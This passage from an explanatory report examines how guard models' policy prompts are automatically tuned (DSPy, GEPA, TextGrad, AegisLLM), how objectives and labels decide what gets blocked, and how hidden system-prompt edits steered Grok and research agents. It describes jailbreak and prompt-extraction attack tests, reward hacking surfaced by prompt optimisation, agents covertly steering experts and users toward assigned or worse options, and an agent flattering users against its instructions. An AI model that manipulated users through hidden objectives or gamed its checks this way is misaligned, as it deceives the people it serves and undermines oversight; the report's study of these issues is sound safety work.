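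π* = argmax over π of (1/N) × Σ μ(g(xᵢ; π), yᵢ).

Here g is the guard, whose weights stay fixed, π is its prompt, xᵢ is one of N items, yᵢ is that item's correct label, and μ scores the verdict. The operator supplies the items, the labels and μ, and the program finds π. It can't try every possible prompt, so it has a language model write a manageable number of candidates.

### One cycle of the search

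Suppose an operator has 200 labelled actions by a coding agent and wants a better policy prompt for its guard. A typical cycle runs as follows:

1. A language model, the optimiser, reads the current prompt and some labelled actions and writes several new versions.
2. The guard judges the actions under each version.
3. Software compares the verdicts with the labels and gives each version a score.
4. The optimiser reads the mistakes and writes a criticism. For example, the prompt forbids deleting files, so the guard allowed a command that deletes branches on a shared server.
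5. The optimiser revises the prompt, perhaps by adding remote branches to the definition of deletion.
6. Software keeps the best version so far and starts again, until the budget runs out.

*SHIELD* (2026) uses this kind of loop for a guard against attacks that exhaust a model's computing resources. The optimiser drafts system prompts, the guard runs with each one on a validation set, and the results go into the request for the next drafts.

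The winning prompt's score usually overstates its accuracy, because the search picks the prompt that did best on those particular items. Suppose 24 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. On 50 items, the best would score about 91%. Real prompts share many errors, which shrinks the effect, but the operator still needs fresh items to measure the winner. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives an example from tuning thresholds rather than wording. The chosen settings met a 10% cap on refusals of harmless requests in the tuning data, but refused 14% on new data.

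### How MIPROv2, GEPA and TextGrad differ

Many of these experiments use DSPy, an open-source library in which a developer specifies a model's inputs, outputs and metric, and an optimiser fills in the prompt. MIPROv2 is DSPy's version of MIPRO, a method Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced. The optimiser first runs the system on training items and saves the successful runs as worked examples. A language model then reads a summary of the data and writes candidate instructions. Finally, the optimiser tests combinations of instructions and examples on small batches, using a statistical model to predict which untested combinations to try next. All the instructions and examples are fixed before this last stage, so a mistake found during the search can't lead to new wording.

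Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that choosing good examples often brought the largest gains, but that instructions mattered more when a task had conditional rules, which make up most of a policy prompt.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the record of a few runs, including any written feedback, and revise the prompt to correct mistakes. If the new prompt scores higher than the old one on the same small batch, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on every validation item. GEPA usually picks the next prompt to revise from those that score best, or tie for best, on at least one item. A prompt that catches an attack all the others miss can therefore shape later versions even if it does badly overall. But the search returns the prompt with the highest average score, which may still miss that attack.

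*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) imitates neural network training, in which software calculates how each number in the network should change to reduce the error, but replaces those calculations with written criticism. One call to a language model criticises the answer, another uses the criticism to explain how the prompt should change, and a third rewrites the prompt. On one reasoning task, the model got 77.8% of answers right with the starting prompt, which told it to think step by step. It got 91.9% right with the final prompt, which told it to list each item with its quantity, add them up and double-check the total.

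In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, GEPA raised scores by 13% overall and MIPROv2 by 5.6%. The tasks included mathematics, fact-checking and keeping private details out of requests, but none involved a guard model.

### Tuning for detection alone

A guard tuned only to catch attacks is not penalised for flagging everything. In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025) used DSPy to tune a guard, with recall (the share of attacks caught) as the only metric. The guard was GPT-4o-mini, a chat model, prompted to detect jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules). Microsoft's content filter blocked so many of the attack messages during tuning that they gave up on tuning the instructions and tuned only the worked examples. They used 50 training messages and 60 development messages, half of them jailbreaks, and tested the result on 50 messages. The counts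 below are calculated from their published percentages, and the totals differ because the filter also blocked some test messages.

| Prompt | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 21 of 21 | 8 of 25 |
| DSPy, before tuning | 14 of 17 | 4 of 24 |
| DSPy, tuned for recall | 19 of 19 | 3 of 25 |

Tuning for recall did not cause many false alarms here, but the sample is small. Three false alarms in 25 is 12%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 30%. Lemos and colleagues attribute part of the perfect recall to the filter, which removed some real jailbreaks.

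The equal mix of messages in the test also makes the guard's flags look more reliable than they would be on the full dataset. On the test, 86% of its flags were correct. In the full dataset, only 666 of 6,142 messages are jailbreaks, so with the same error rates about half of its flags would be wrong.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Lemos and colleagues tuned GPT-4o-mini's prompt twice to detect faulty code, which is not a safety task, changing only the metric that the search optimised. With the prompt tuned for recall, the model caught 96.0% of the faulty snippets, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 56% of the sound ones. With the prompt tuned to match the labels, it caught 94.6% and wrongly flagged about 31%. For Llama 3.1 70B, which had missed nearly 30% of the faulty snippets before tuning, the recall metric gave the better F1. A metric that counts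 only one kind of error does least damage when the model starts out prone to that error.

### Uneven gains across threats

*AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses one guard to check questions before they reach a chat model and another to check the model's answers. Cai and colleagues used MIPRO to tune the first guard on 100 questions. Half came from WMDP, a benchmark of questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that could help someone build weapons, and half were ordinary exam questions. The search rewarded correct verdicts and penalised misses and false flags. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of questions flagged before and after tuning.

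| Model used as the guard | Cybersecurity | Biology | Chemistry | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.1 → 97.4 | 87.6 → 99.1 | 67.4 → 97.3 | 5.4 → 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 83.5 → 96.3 | 81.1 → 91.1 | 91.9 → 93.1 | 12.7 → 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.4 → 94.8 | 97.1 → 92.8 | 97.5 → 98.0 | 2.9 → 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0 → 81.3 | 71.9 → 91.3 | 83.5 → 96.4 | 3.7 → 4.9 |

Most of this is a gain in discriminability rather than strictness. Two of the guards flagged fewer ordinary questions after tuning, and Llama's d', calculated from average figures, rose from about 2.3 to 3.4. The guards probably learned from the labelled questions which topics the operator wanted to restrict, much as coding agents did from Beno's examples. But the tuning and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from recognising WMDP's style.

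Qwen's average detection rose by 7.5 points, but the share of biology questions it missed rose from 2.9% to 7.2%. The reward covered all restricted questions together, and a large gain on cybersecurity outweighed the loss on biology.

The choice of examples also affected which jailbreaks the system stopped. Cai and colleagues tuned the system on five examples each of 5, 10 or all 15 of a set of strong attacks. It then refused 60.7%, 67.0% and 73.0% of requests, respectively, across the full set of attacks. The refusal rate for harmless requests that look dangerous rose from 8.7% to 10.3%.

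### Scores that leave something out

The guardrails in Abdulkadir's *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) combine a chat model's safety system prompt with a separate classifier that can replace its answers. Abdulkadir wrote four optional safety instructions and three filter settings, which makes 48 combinations. Optuna, a standard tool for tuning software settings, searched for the combination with the lowest value of

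score = 0.4 × malware successes + 0.4 × jailbreak successes + 0.1 × harmful answers to harmless requests + 0.1 × response time.

Abdulkadir chose the weights by hand and scaled the four terms to make them comparable. Optuna found settings about as good as those found by testing all 48 combinations, in about an eighth of the time.

However, no term directly counts refusals of harmless requests. Abdulkadir uses the third term as a stand-in, but a refusal isn't a harmful answer. With an accurate classifier, a system that refused everything would score perfectly on the first three terms.

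The classifier doesn't seem to have been accurate. The "mild" filter replaces an answer with a refusal if the classifier gives it at least a 50% chance of being harmful. The same classifier then measures how many attacks succeeded, and without any safety instructions it still counted 90% of the jailbreaks as successes. If both steps used the same cut-off, every answer it counted as a success was actually a refusal. The "strict" filter also blocks less than the "mild" one, because it requires an 80% chance of harm. Optuna did optimise this score, but lowering it may not have made the system safer.

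Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, used a measure that a system can't satisfy by refusing everything. Half of their safety score is the refusal rate on unsafe requests and half is the compliance rate on matched harmless ones. An AI coding agent rewrote both the prompts and the surrounding code of a chat model to maximise

R = accuracy + λₛ × safety − λₜ × tokens,

with λₛ set to 1 and λₜ set so that saving 1,000 tokens was worth one percentage point of accuracy.

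In Mukherjee and Tanjim's safety tests, whether a request counts as safe depends on who is asking. A request to buy a bottle of tequila is unsafe from a user who has mentioned having hepatitis, but harmless from an ordinary member of the public. The joint search reached a safety score of 0.781, compared with 0.569 for an earlier system that used the same search method but optimised only for accuracy. Prompts tuned with TextGrad, GEPA and MIPROv2 scored 0.747, 0.669 and 0.641. Part of the joint search's advantage came from written safety guidance given to the coding agent, since its score fell to 0.716 without it.

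The search produced a system that first sorts each user into one of three groups: ordinary, having a relevant condition, or close to a crisis. It then refuses requests based partly on the user's group. This is a substantial policy about how to treat people with health conditions, and it emerged because it scored well against the benchmark's labels.

### The same attack in a different category

Tuning can also change how a model classifies the attacks it faces. In *Securing Multi-Agent GIS Systems*, Gao, Kotta and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial assistant that helps customers find satellite images and other map data. One language-model agent talks to the customer, another recommends products, and helper agents work out the place and dates. The agents enforce the safety rules themselves, so the results concern chat models with safety system prompts, not a separate guard.

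Gao and colleagues used DSPy to add examples of attacks, with suitable responses, to the agents' system prompts. This took about a minute per prompt. To test the effect, they had a language model play eight kinds of attacker, each with up to three turns to reach its goal, and ran 100 conversations per attacker before tuning and 100 after. The attackers, the agents and the judge that decided who had won all used the same model, a version of Grok.

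| Attacker's goal | Success before tuning | Success after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the system prompt and internal addresses | 0% | 0% |
| Obtain passwords and access keys | 0% | 0% |
| Get help with unrelated tasks, such as recipes | 77% | 66% |
| Draw the agent into casual chat | 12% | 10% |
| Use rival firms' prices to apply pressure | 39% | 39.4% |
| Get products with impossible specifications | 29% | 31% |
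| Get recommendations without naming a place | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| Break the required output format | 1% | 0% |

The only sizeable change is an 11-point drop for unrelated tasks, and even that could be chance (95% interval about −1 to 23). Gao and colleagues attribute it to the agent turning quick defeats into full three-turn defences. But a conversation ended as soon as the attacker won, so any that ended early was a defeat by definition. First-turn defeats barely changed, from 34 to 31, while second-turn defeats fell from 30 to 19, so if the improvement is real, the agent mainly got better at repeating a refusal.

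The recommendation agent didn't improve. Gao and colleagues say this is because it was designed to answer without written reasoning, so the examples had no intermediate step to influence.

The customer-facing agent writes out its reasoning and names the kinds of threat it sees. Before tuning, it split the requests for recipes and game code between "jailbreak" and "off topic". Afterwards it mostly labelled them "jailbreak" and used "off topic" much less often. For attempts at casual chat, its labels shifted from "jailbreak" towards "off topic". It still labelled attempts to extract the system prompt "jailbreak", but it also began to flag many of them as attacks on the output format. Its labels for questions about rivals' prices hardly changed.

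These changes are largely separate from changes in how often attacks succeed. The agent blocked every attempt to extract the system prompt before and after tuning, but described those attempts differently afterwards. An operator that tracked only successful attacks would have missed the difference, while one that used the categories to suspend accounts or alert a security team could have started treating people who asked for a recipe as attackers.

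Gao and colleagues describe the new labels as more precise, but they had no correct labels to compare them with. "Off topic" seems the better description of a customer who asks a satellite-image service for a recipe, although in this test the customer really was an attacker. They also didn't repeat the test with the original prompt or with a different set of examples, so it is unclear how much of the shift was due to noise or to the particular examples.

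### How the objective decides whose requests are blocked

A simple objective makes the operator's choices easier to see:

score = detection − λ × false alarms.

The number λ sets how heavily a false alarm counts. Suppose a search has found four prompts for a guard, all with a d' of 2.4 and differing only in strictness.

| Prompt | Detection | False alarms | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
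| A | 53% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.48 | **0.43** |
| B | 74% | 4% | 0.74 | 0.70 | **0.54** | 0.34 |
| C | 82% | 6.7% | 0.82 | **0.75** | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| D | 94% | 20% | **0.94** | 0.74 | −0.06 | −1.06 |

Each value of λ selects a different prompt, shown in bold. If the guard receives 99,000 safe requests, prompt A blocks 990 of them and prompt D blocks 19,800.

Behind λ lies a judgement about costs. If a share u of requests is unsafe, the value that minimises total harm is

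λ = [(1 − u) / u] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If 1% of requests are unsafe, λ = 1 means that one missed attack is as bad as 99 wrongly blocked requests. An operator makes this judgement whenever it maximises accuracy on a test set that is half unsafe, because accuracy on such a set is (detection + 1 − false alarms) / 2, which is highest when detection − false alarms is highest. Cai and colleagues' tuning set was also half unsafe. Lemos and colleagues rewarded recall alone, which sets λ to 0.

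Other teams use a fixed limit instead of a penalty. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), an AI agent tunes guard prompts for balanced accuracy, with false alarms capped at 1%. The agent can't modify the code that calculates the scores. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) caps the share of missed attacks at a chosen level α and lets through as many harmless requests as possible. A limit is easier to explain to outsiders than λ, but someone still has to choose it.

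Weights on threat categories work similarly. In Cai and colleagues' results, tuning raised Qwen's detection rate by 26.4 points on cybersecurity and lowered it by 4.3 points on biology. Leaving aside chemistry and false alarms, the tuned prompt is better unless the operator gives biology more than about six times the weight of cybersecurity. An operator much more worried about pandemics than hacking might reasonably keep the old prompt.

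The objective can also favour a prompt that wrongly blocks one group far more often than others. Suppose that 2% of safe requests come from security researchers. One prompt wrongly blocks 40% of theirs and 0.5% of everyone else's, for an overall rate of 1.3%. Another wrongly blocks 2% of each group's. If both catch unsafe requests equally well, the first prompt scores better on the objective, even though it wrongly blocks researchers 80 times as often as other people. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) addresses this by requiring the search to keep the false-positive rate for protected groups close to the rate under the original policy while it maximises F1 averaged over the possible decisions.

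The labels can matter as much as the formula. A tuning set might contain 40 clearly unsafe requests, 40 clearly safe ones and 10 questions about how ransomware works. Suppose two prompts each catch 36 of the unsafe requests and wrongly flag 2 of the safe ones, but only one blocks the ransomware questions. The table gives their scores with λ = 1.

| How annotators label the ransomware questions | Prompt that blocks them | Prompt that allows them |
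|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The annotators' decision on ten questions determines which prompt wins, and so whether students and journalists can ask about ransomware.

The finished prompt doesn't contain λ, the weights or the full set of labels, but it may contain some of their effects, such as a rule against explaining malware or a few of the labelled examples. A reader could object to that rule, but couldn't tell whether it came from the operator's policy, an annotator's guess or a weight that someone set to 0.4. A preference for strictness may be even harder to see, since prompts that look equivalent can make the classifier flag very different amounts of content.

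### What a reader can learn from a tuned prompt

The instructions in a tuned prompt may not explain why it works. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tuned prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, arithmetic and logic puzzles. They then repeated the tuning with deliberately wrong answers in the feedback. If written criticism worked like a gradient, the wrong answers should have made the model less accurate, but its accuracy on new questions didn't fall significantly. Their explanation is that tuning mostly encourages general habits, such as reasoning at length or not giving up, and rarely adds anything learned from individual questions.

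Labels may still decide what a guard blocks, although this finding seems to suggest otherwise. A science question has the same right answer even when the feedback is wrong, and the model can often give that answer already, whereas a guard's labels partly define the right answer. The labels are also used again when the search chooses between finished prompts. In the arithmetic task, using wrong answers at that stage as well lowered accuracy, though that result rests on only five runs. None of these studies repeated the test on a guard model.

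Melcer and colleagues also analysed one very successful prompt for the logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to work out whether three people are lying, and occasionally the correct answer for one of them is "unknown". They tested the prompt with each of its eight main sections removed in turn, then tested each section alone, and found that one section had a clear effect on accuracy. That section contained the false claim that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". The claim raised the score because the model answered "unknown" too often, and discouraging that answer fixed more errors than it caused.

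The false claim came from an error in the feedback, which a language model had written. The feedback stated that a puzzle had a definite solution when it didn't, and the optimiser turned this into a general rule. When the feedback contained the true answers instead, the tuned prompts usually gave the more accurate advice to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". These prompts scored lower because the model often still answered "unknown" too soon.

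The same thing could happen to a guard. A search run on mostly harmless actions might add a statement to the prompt that the user has already approved all network access, only because the statement reduces false alarms. An auditor could mistake it for a fact about the company.

Reading a tuned prompt still has some use. Someone who read the puzzle prompt would have correctly predicted that the model would answer "unknown" less often. But they couldn't have known that the claim was false without checking the puzzles, or that the other seven sections contributed little. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) supports this view. It used GEPA on tasks with a built-in way to cheat, such as exam questions that come with hints to the answer. The tuned prompts often describe the cheat in plain words, though many of their other instructions do nothing and some prompts cause bad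 behaviour without describing it.

Other evidence suggests that reading a prompt can mislead a reviewer about how it will behave. Gao and colleagues deleted the explicit prohibitions from the mapping agent's prompt and then tuned it. Attackers who wanted help with unrelated tasks succeeded 60% of the time against the tuned prompt, compared with 77% against the original. Someone who looked only for prohibitions would have judged the safer prompt to be the weaker one. Nor could a reader have told from Zhang's two near-identical instructions to an LLM judge that one would label almost twice as many of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful.

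Searches that only maximise the probability of a desired answer tend to return unintelligible strings that still work, according to *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026). MIPROv2, GEPA and TextGrad avoid this because a language model writes their candidates in ordinary prose. Even so, *Promptimizer* (2025), a tool for personal content filters, is based on the view that standard optimisers make prompts harder to interpret. It restricts each change to adding or editing one rule about what to include or exclude, and shows the best candidates to the user.

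The most reliable check, which Melcer and colleagues used, is to remove one part of the prompt at a time and see which verdicts change. For a prompt with eight sections, that takes eight extra runs over the test items, or more if the verdicts are noisy. It also requires the guard and a set of items to judge, so an outsider who has only the prompt's text can't do it.

Gong and Wen (2026) note in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* that a prompt tuned for one benchmark often loses its advantage on another, and that switching to a different underlying model doesn't remove the problem. An operator would therefore need to retest a tuned guard prompt when using it on a different kind of traffic.

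## When has hidden prompt text steered what AI systems do?

Companies also edit prompts by hand in products already in use, and outsiders have documented the effects of some of those edits. The cases and experiments here concern the system prompts of chat assistants and agents. They show that prompt text can change a language model's behaviour, but they aren't evidence that anyone has abused a guard model's prompt.

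### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network X, so many people see its answers and notice when they change.

In February 2025, X users found that someone had altered Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it wouldn't name Musk, according to PolitiFact. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that xAI admitted a change to the system prompt had shielded Musk and Donald Trump, and blamed it on an employee who had come from OpenAI. xAI removed the text. But in tests that April, Grok still didn't repeat its old criticism of the two men, although xAI maintained that the prompt had stayed the same. Retraining could explain this, as could a change in the posts and web pages that Grok retrieves.

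The next edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt of the bot that replies on X. Grok then began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts, including a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. When users complained that this was off-topic, it apologised and then returned to the subject. VentureBeat reproduces xAI's statement, which calls the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Neowin (2025) reports that the person responsible, whom xAI never named, had bypassed the company's existing review of prompt changes.

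The edit may have affected more than its intended subject. On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, which it attributed to "mainstream" sources. The new prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, and The Decoder suggests that Grok applied this instruction to the Holocaust. xAI didn't clarify whether the edit and the Holocaust answer were connected. By 21 May Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

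xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts in a public code repository, which makes it possible to date many of the later edits. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce several from July. The table adds the edit that came just before them, which Fortune (2025) dates to 7 July and The Decoder to 6 July.

| Date in July 2025 | Change to the published prompt |
|---|---|
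| 6 or 7 | Added: assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and don't avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated |
| 9 | Removed: the line about politically incorrect claims |
| 12 | Added: a response "can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated" |
| 15 | Removed: a line that allowed vulgarity and told Grok to "never parrot the crap from context" |
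| 15 | Added: answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok |

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". The new line about politically incorrect claims looks like the obvious cause, and xAI deleted it the next day. But xAI blamed different text. Its explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that a software update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. This time xAI held no individual responsible. (Neumann, Pi and Singh write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" in July, but that was its explanation in May.)

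To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions and watched what changed, much as Melcer and colleagues did with their tuned puzzle prompt. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reproduces the three lines xAI identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two instructed it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, but they could still have produced the posts, because a bot instructed to match the tone of a hateful message and be engaging may well write something hateful.

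Outsiders would find this hard to check. Willison found that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the published history of Grok's prompts. If xAI's account is right, someone who searched the repository on 8 July for the cause would have blamed the wrong line.

Grok's everyday political answers also shifted, according to The Decoder's summary of tests in which *The New York Times* put political questions to it on different dates. After receiving the instruction to be politically incorrect, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, which the newspaper took as a sign that a system prompt gives only limited control.

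The last edit in the table addressed a fault that apparently didn't come from an instruction. The new Grok 4 model sometimes responded to the question "What do you think?" by searching for what Musk or xAI had said on the topic. xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison, was that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, identified xAI as its maker, and tried to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt to address this. Neumann, Pi and Singh note that OpenAI had used the same kind of quick repair when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

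### A hidden lean in a coding agent

Grok's answers changed soon after its prompt did, but xAI could have changed other things at the same time. An Anthropic experiment, reported in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), avoided this problem by assigning the hidden text at random. It tested the assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when an agent writes the code and runs the numbers.

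For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped its farms, then recommend expanding or ending the programme.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices they faced on the way, each with two defensible options. They could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. They could compare the farms' results directly, with adjustments, or compare changes in those results over time. They could cover the cooperative's whole membership or only the farms enrolled in the programme. They could also weight farms by production or count each one equally.

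In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each participant and each choice. The researchers wrote this preference into a system prompt that participants couldn't see, along with instructions to stay honest, never falsify data, and change position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

The participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The study's main estimate expresses the same result as a difference. If people follow the agent equally often whichever side it takes, 86% choose option A when the agent favours A, and 14% choose A when it favours B. The effect of the lean is therefore

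0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72,

or 72 percentage points. Assuming that nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip settled about 72% of the choices. The other 28% would have gone the same way whatever the agent favoured, and half of those matched its lean by luck.

Many participants probably had no prior view to change. In 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But participants who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them.

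The agent also had a lean on the final recommendation, but the direct effect of that lean, 17 points, wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). Yet the leans on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. So steering the intermediate steps may also steer the conclusion. Herdagdelen and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, and it is rough because the four earlier leans can combine in 16 ways, which leaves about three participants for each combination.

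When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the experts repeated one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and none suspected that anyone had assigned the agent a position.

The study is only limited evidence that experts accept whatever an agent tells them. Both options were reasonable, so participants lost little by going along with the agent. They knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, also points out that the task was low-stakes and fairly value-neutral, and expects people to be harder to influence when they care more about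 the outcome.

The agent would not have been neutral without the hidden text. In a comparison without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The system prompt replaced a preference from training with one assigned by coin flip, and the participants would have seen neither.

An experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* tested what happens when the hidden aim is bad for the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes its design. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate four options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a deliberately worse option. These advisers multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly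 five to eight. If a fifth of people had initially preferred a worse option, multiplying the odds by five would raise that share to 56%.

In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. People noticed some difference in quality, but most didn't recognise the advice as harmful. A developer could give a model a hidden objective through either training or a prompt, so the experiment mainly shows how people respond to a model that has one.

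### The same fact in the system prompt and in the user's message

Operators sometimes use the system prompt to tell a model who it is talking to. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether this information affects models differently there than in the user's message. They used six chat models from 2024 and 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist", "Christian" and "union leader".

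In their first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, for an audience from each of the 50 groups. A separate program scored how negative every text was. For a described group j, the bias is the gap between the most and least negative text across all audiences i:

Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ.

A model that describes centrists the same way to everyone scores 0 for centrists. Neumann and colleagues averaged the scores over all the groups, then subtracted the average for the user's message from the average for the system prompt.

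| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

A positive number means that the descriptions varied more with the audience when the system prompt named the audience than when the user's message did. The number was positive for five of the six models, all except GPT-4o mini, and was higher for each company's larger model. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but wrote neutrally that centrists draw ideas from both left and right when the user's own message did so.

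Position may not be the main reason. The user message said only "I am" followed by the description, while the system prompt said "You are talking to" such a person and added an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model could easily read that instruction as a request to write from a socialist's point of view, and some of the smaller models went further and wrote as if they belonged to the group. To isolate the effect of position, an experimenter would have to put the same sentences in both places. Still, the result shows how one vague sentence in a system prompt can slant a user's answers without the user knowing why, even if the operator who added it only wanted a friendlier tone.

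In the other experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, including loans, disaster relief and organ transplants. The user's identity was irrelevant to the right order. Neumann and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with the one the model gave without any information about the user. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rankings differed more from that baseline when the identity was in the system prompt than when the user stated it.

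In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D when the user identified as Black in their message, and A, C, B, D when that information was in the system prompt. Only one of the six pairs changes order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. That swap could decide whether B or C gets an organ. In the system prompt version, Gemini also answered in a caricature of Black American speech.

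The pattern was less regular when the prompts only hinted at an identity through tastes and habits. In that version, it was the user's message that moved the larger models' rankings further from the baseline. All six models are now old, and newer ones may handle both kinds of prompt differently.

### Instructions that the model didn't follow

An operator's instruction can also fail to produce the behaviour it describes. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari, 2026) compared the system prompt of a GPT-4o career-advice agent with all 17,930 turns of its conversations in two studies. The agent kept to rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on reply length, but often broke others. The prompt told it not to flatter people, but it praised them in half of its turns. The prompt also told it to challenge people gently, which it almost never did.

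People who used this agent ended up less committed to their career plans, and more doubtful, than people who answered the same questions in a written survey. Harari links the doubt to the agent's repeated questioning. The survey posed each decision once, while the agent asked again whenever someone hesitated, and the people it pressed hardest ended up the most doubtful. Someone judging the agent by its prompt would have wrongly expected gentle challenges and no flattery.

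### Changes to safety rules and to guards

Some edits to an assistant's prompt change what it is allowed to do, which is closer to what a safety classifier does. Neumann, Pi and Singh describe one such edit in the published system prompts of Claude, Anthropic's chat model. An earlier version permitted creative writing with sexual or violent themes as long as it didn't directly promote harmful activities. Within months, a later version prohibited "graphic sexual or violent creative writing content" altogether. Their study compares only the wording of the prompts and doesn't measure whether Claude refused more stories.

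Guard policies also change, and some of these changes are ordinary maintenance, such as OpenAI's adjustments to its policies after a launch. Hosted guards can change without any action by the customer, as two of the guards in Beno's tests seem to have done. The cause could be an edited prompt, an updated model or just different hardware, and a customer can't tell which from the verdicts.

An unannounced edit to a guard's prompt would probably be harder to notice than the edits to Grok's. Grok's replies were public, and a lecture on South Africa under a picture of a dog was obviously out of place. A guard's verdict usually reaches one user, as a refusal or a blocked action, and that user doesn't know whether the same request would have been allowed a week earlier. Suppose an operator added a rule that blocked every question about one rival company, and those questions made up 0.1% of all requests.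 The share of requests blocked would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, which an outsider tracking only the overall rate couldn't distinguish from ordinary drift. The outsider would have to send the guard questions about that company before and after the edit to find the rule.

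## Does control of a guard's prompt give unaccountable control over agents?

An operator can add a rule to a guard's policy prompt in one sentence, and the people whose requests the rule blocks may never read it. When an agent needs the guard's approval before it acts, whoever writes the policy prompt decides part of what the agent may do. The worry that this gives operators unaccountable control combines three claims: that policy prompts confer power, that the power is hidden, and that operators misuse it. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For instance, Anthropic publishes the default rules of its Claude Code guard, so they aren't hidden, but they still stop commands on programmers' own machines.

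Power that nobody can check requires five conditions, and outsiders can test each of them at least roughly.

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The text has a real effect | Change the text and run the guard on the same items |
| Its author has discretion | Find out who else has to agree before the rule changes |
| The people affected cannot see it | Find out whether they can read the policy, or at least learn that the guard has acted |
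| They cannot contest it | Follow a wrongly blocked request until somebody corrects the mistake |
| It applies across many agents at once | Count the products that use the guard, and the alternatives to them |

None of the five depends on the operator's motives. A well-meaning operator could meet all of them.

### One model with two sets of permissions

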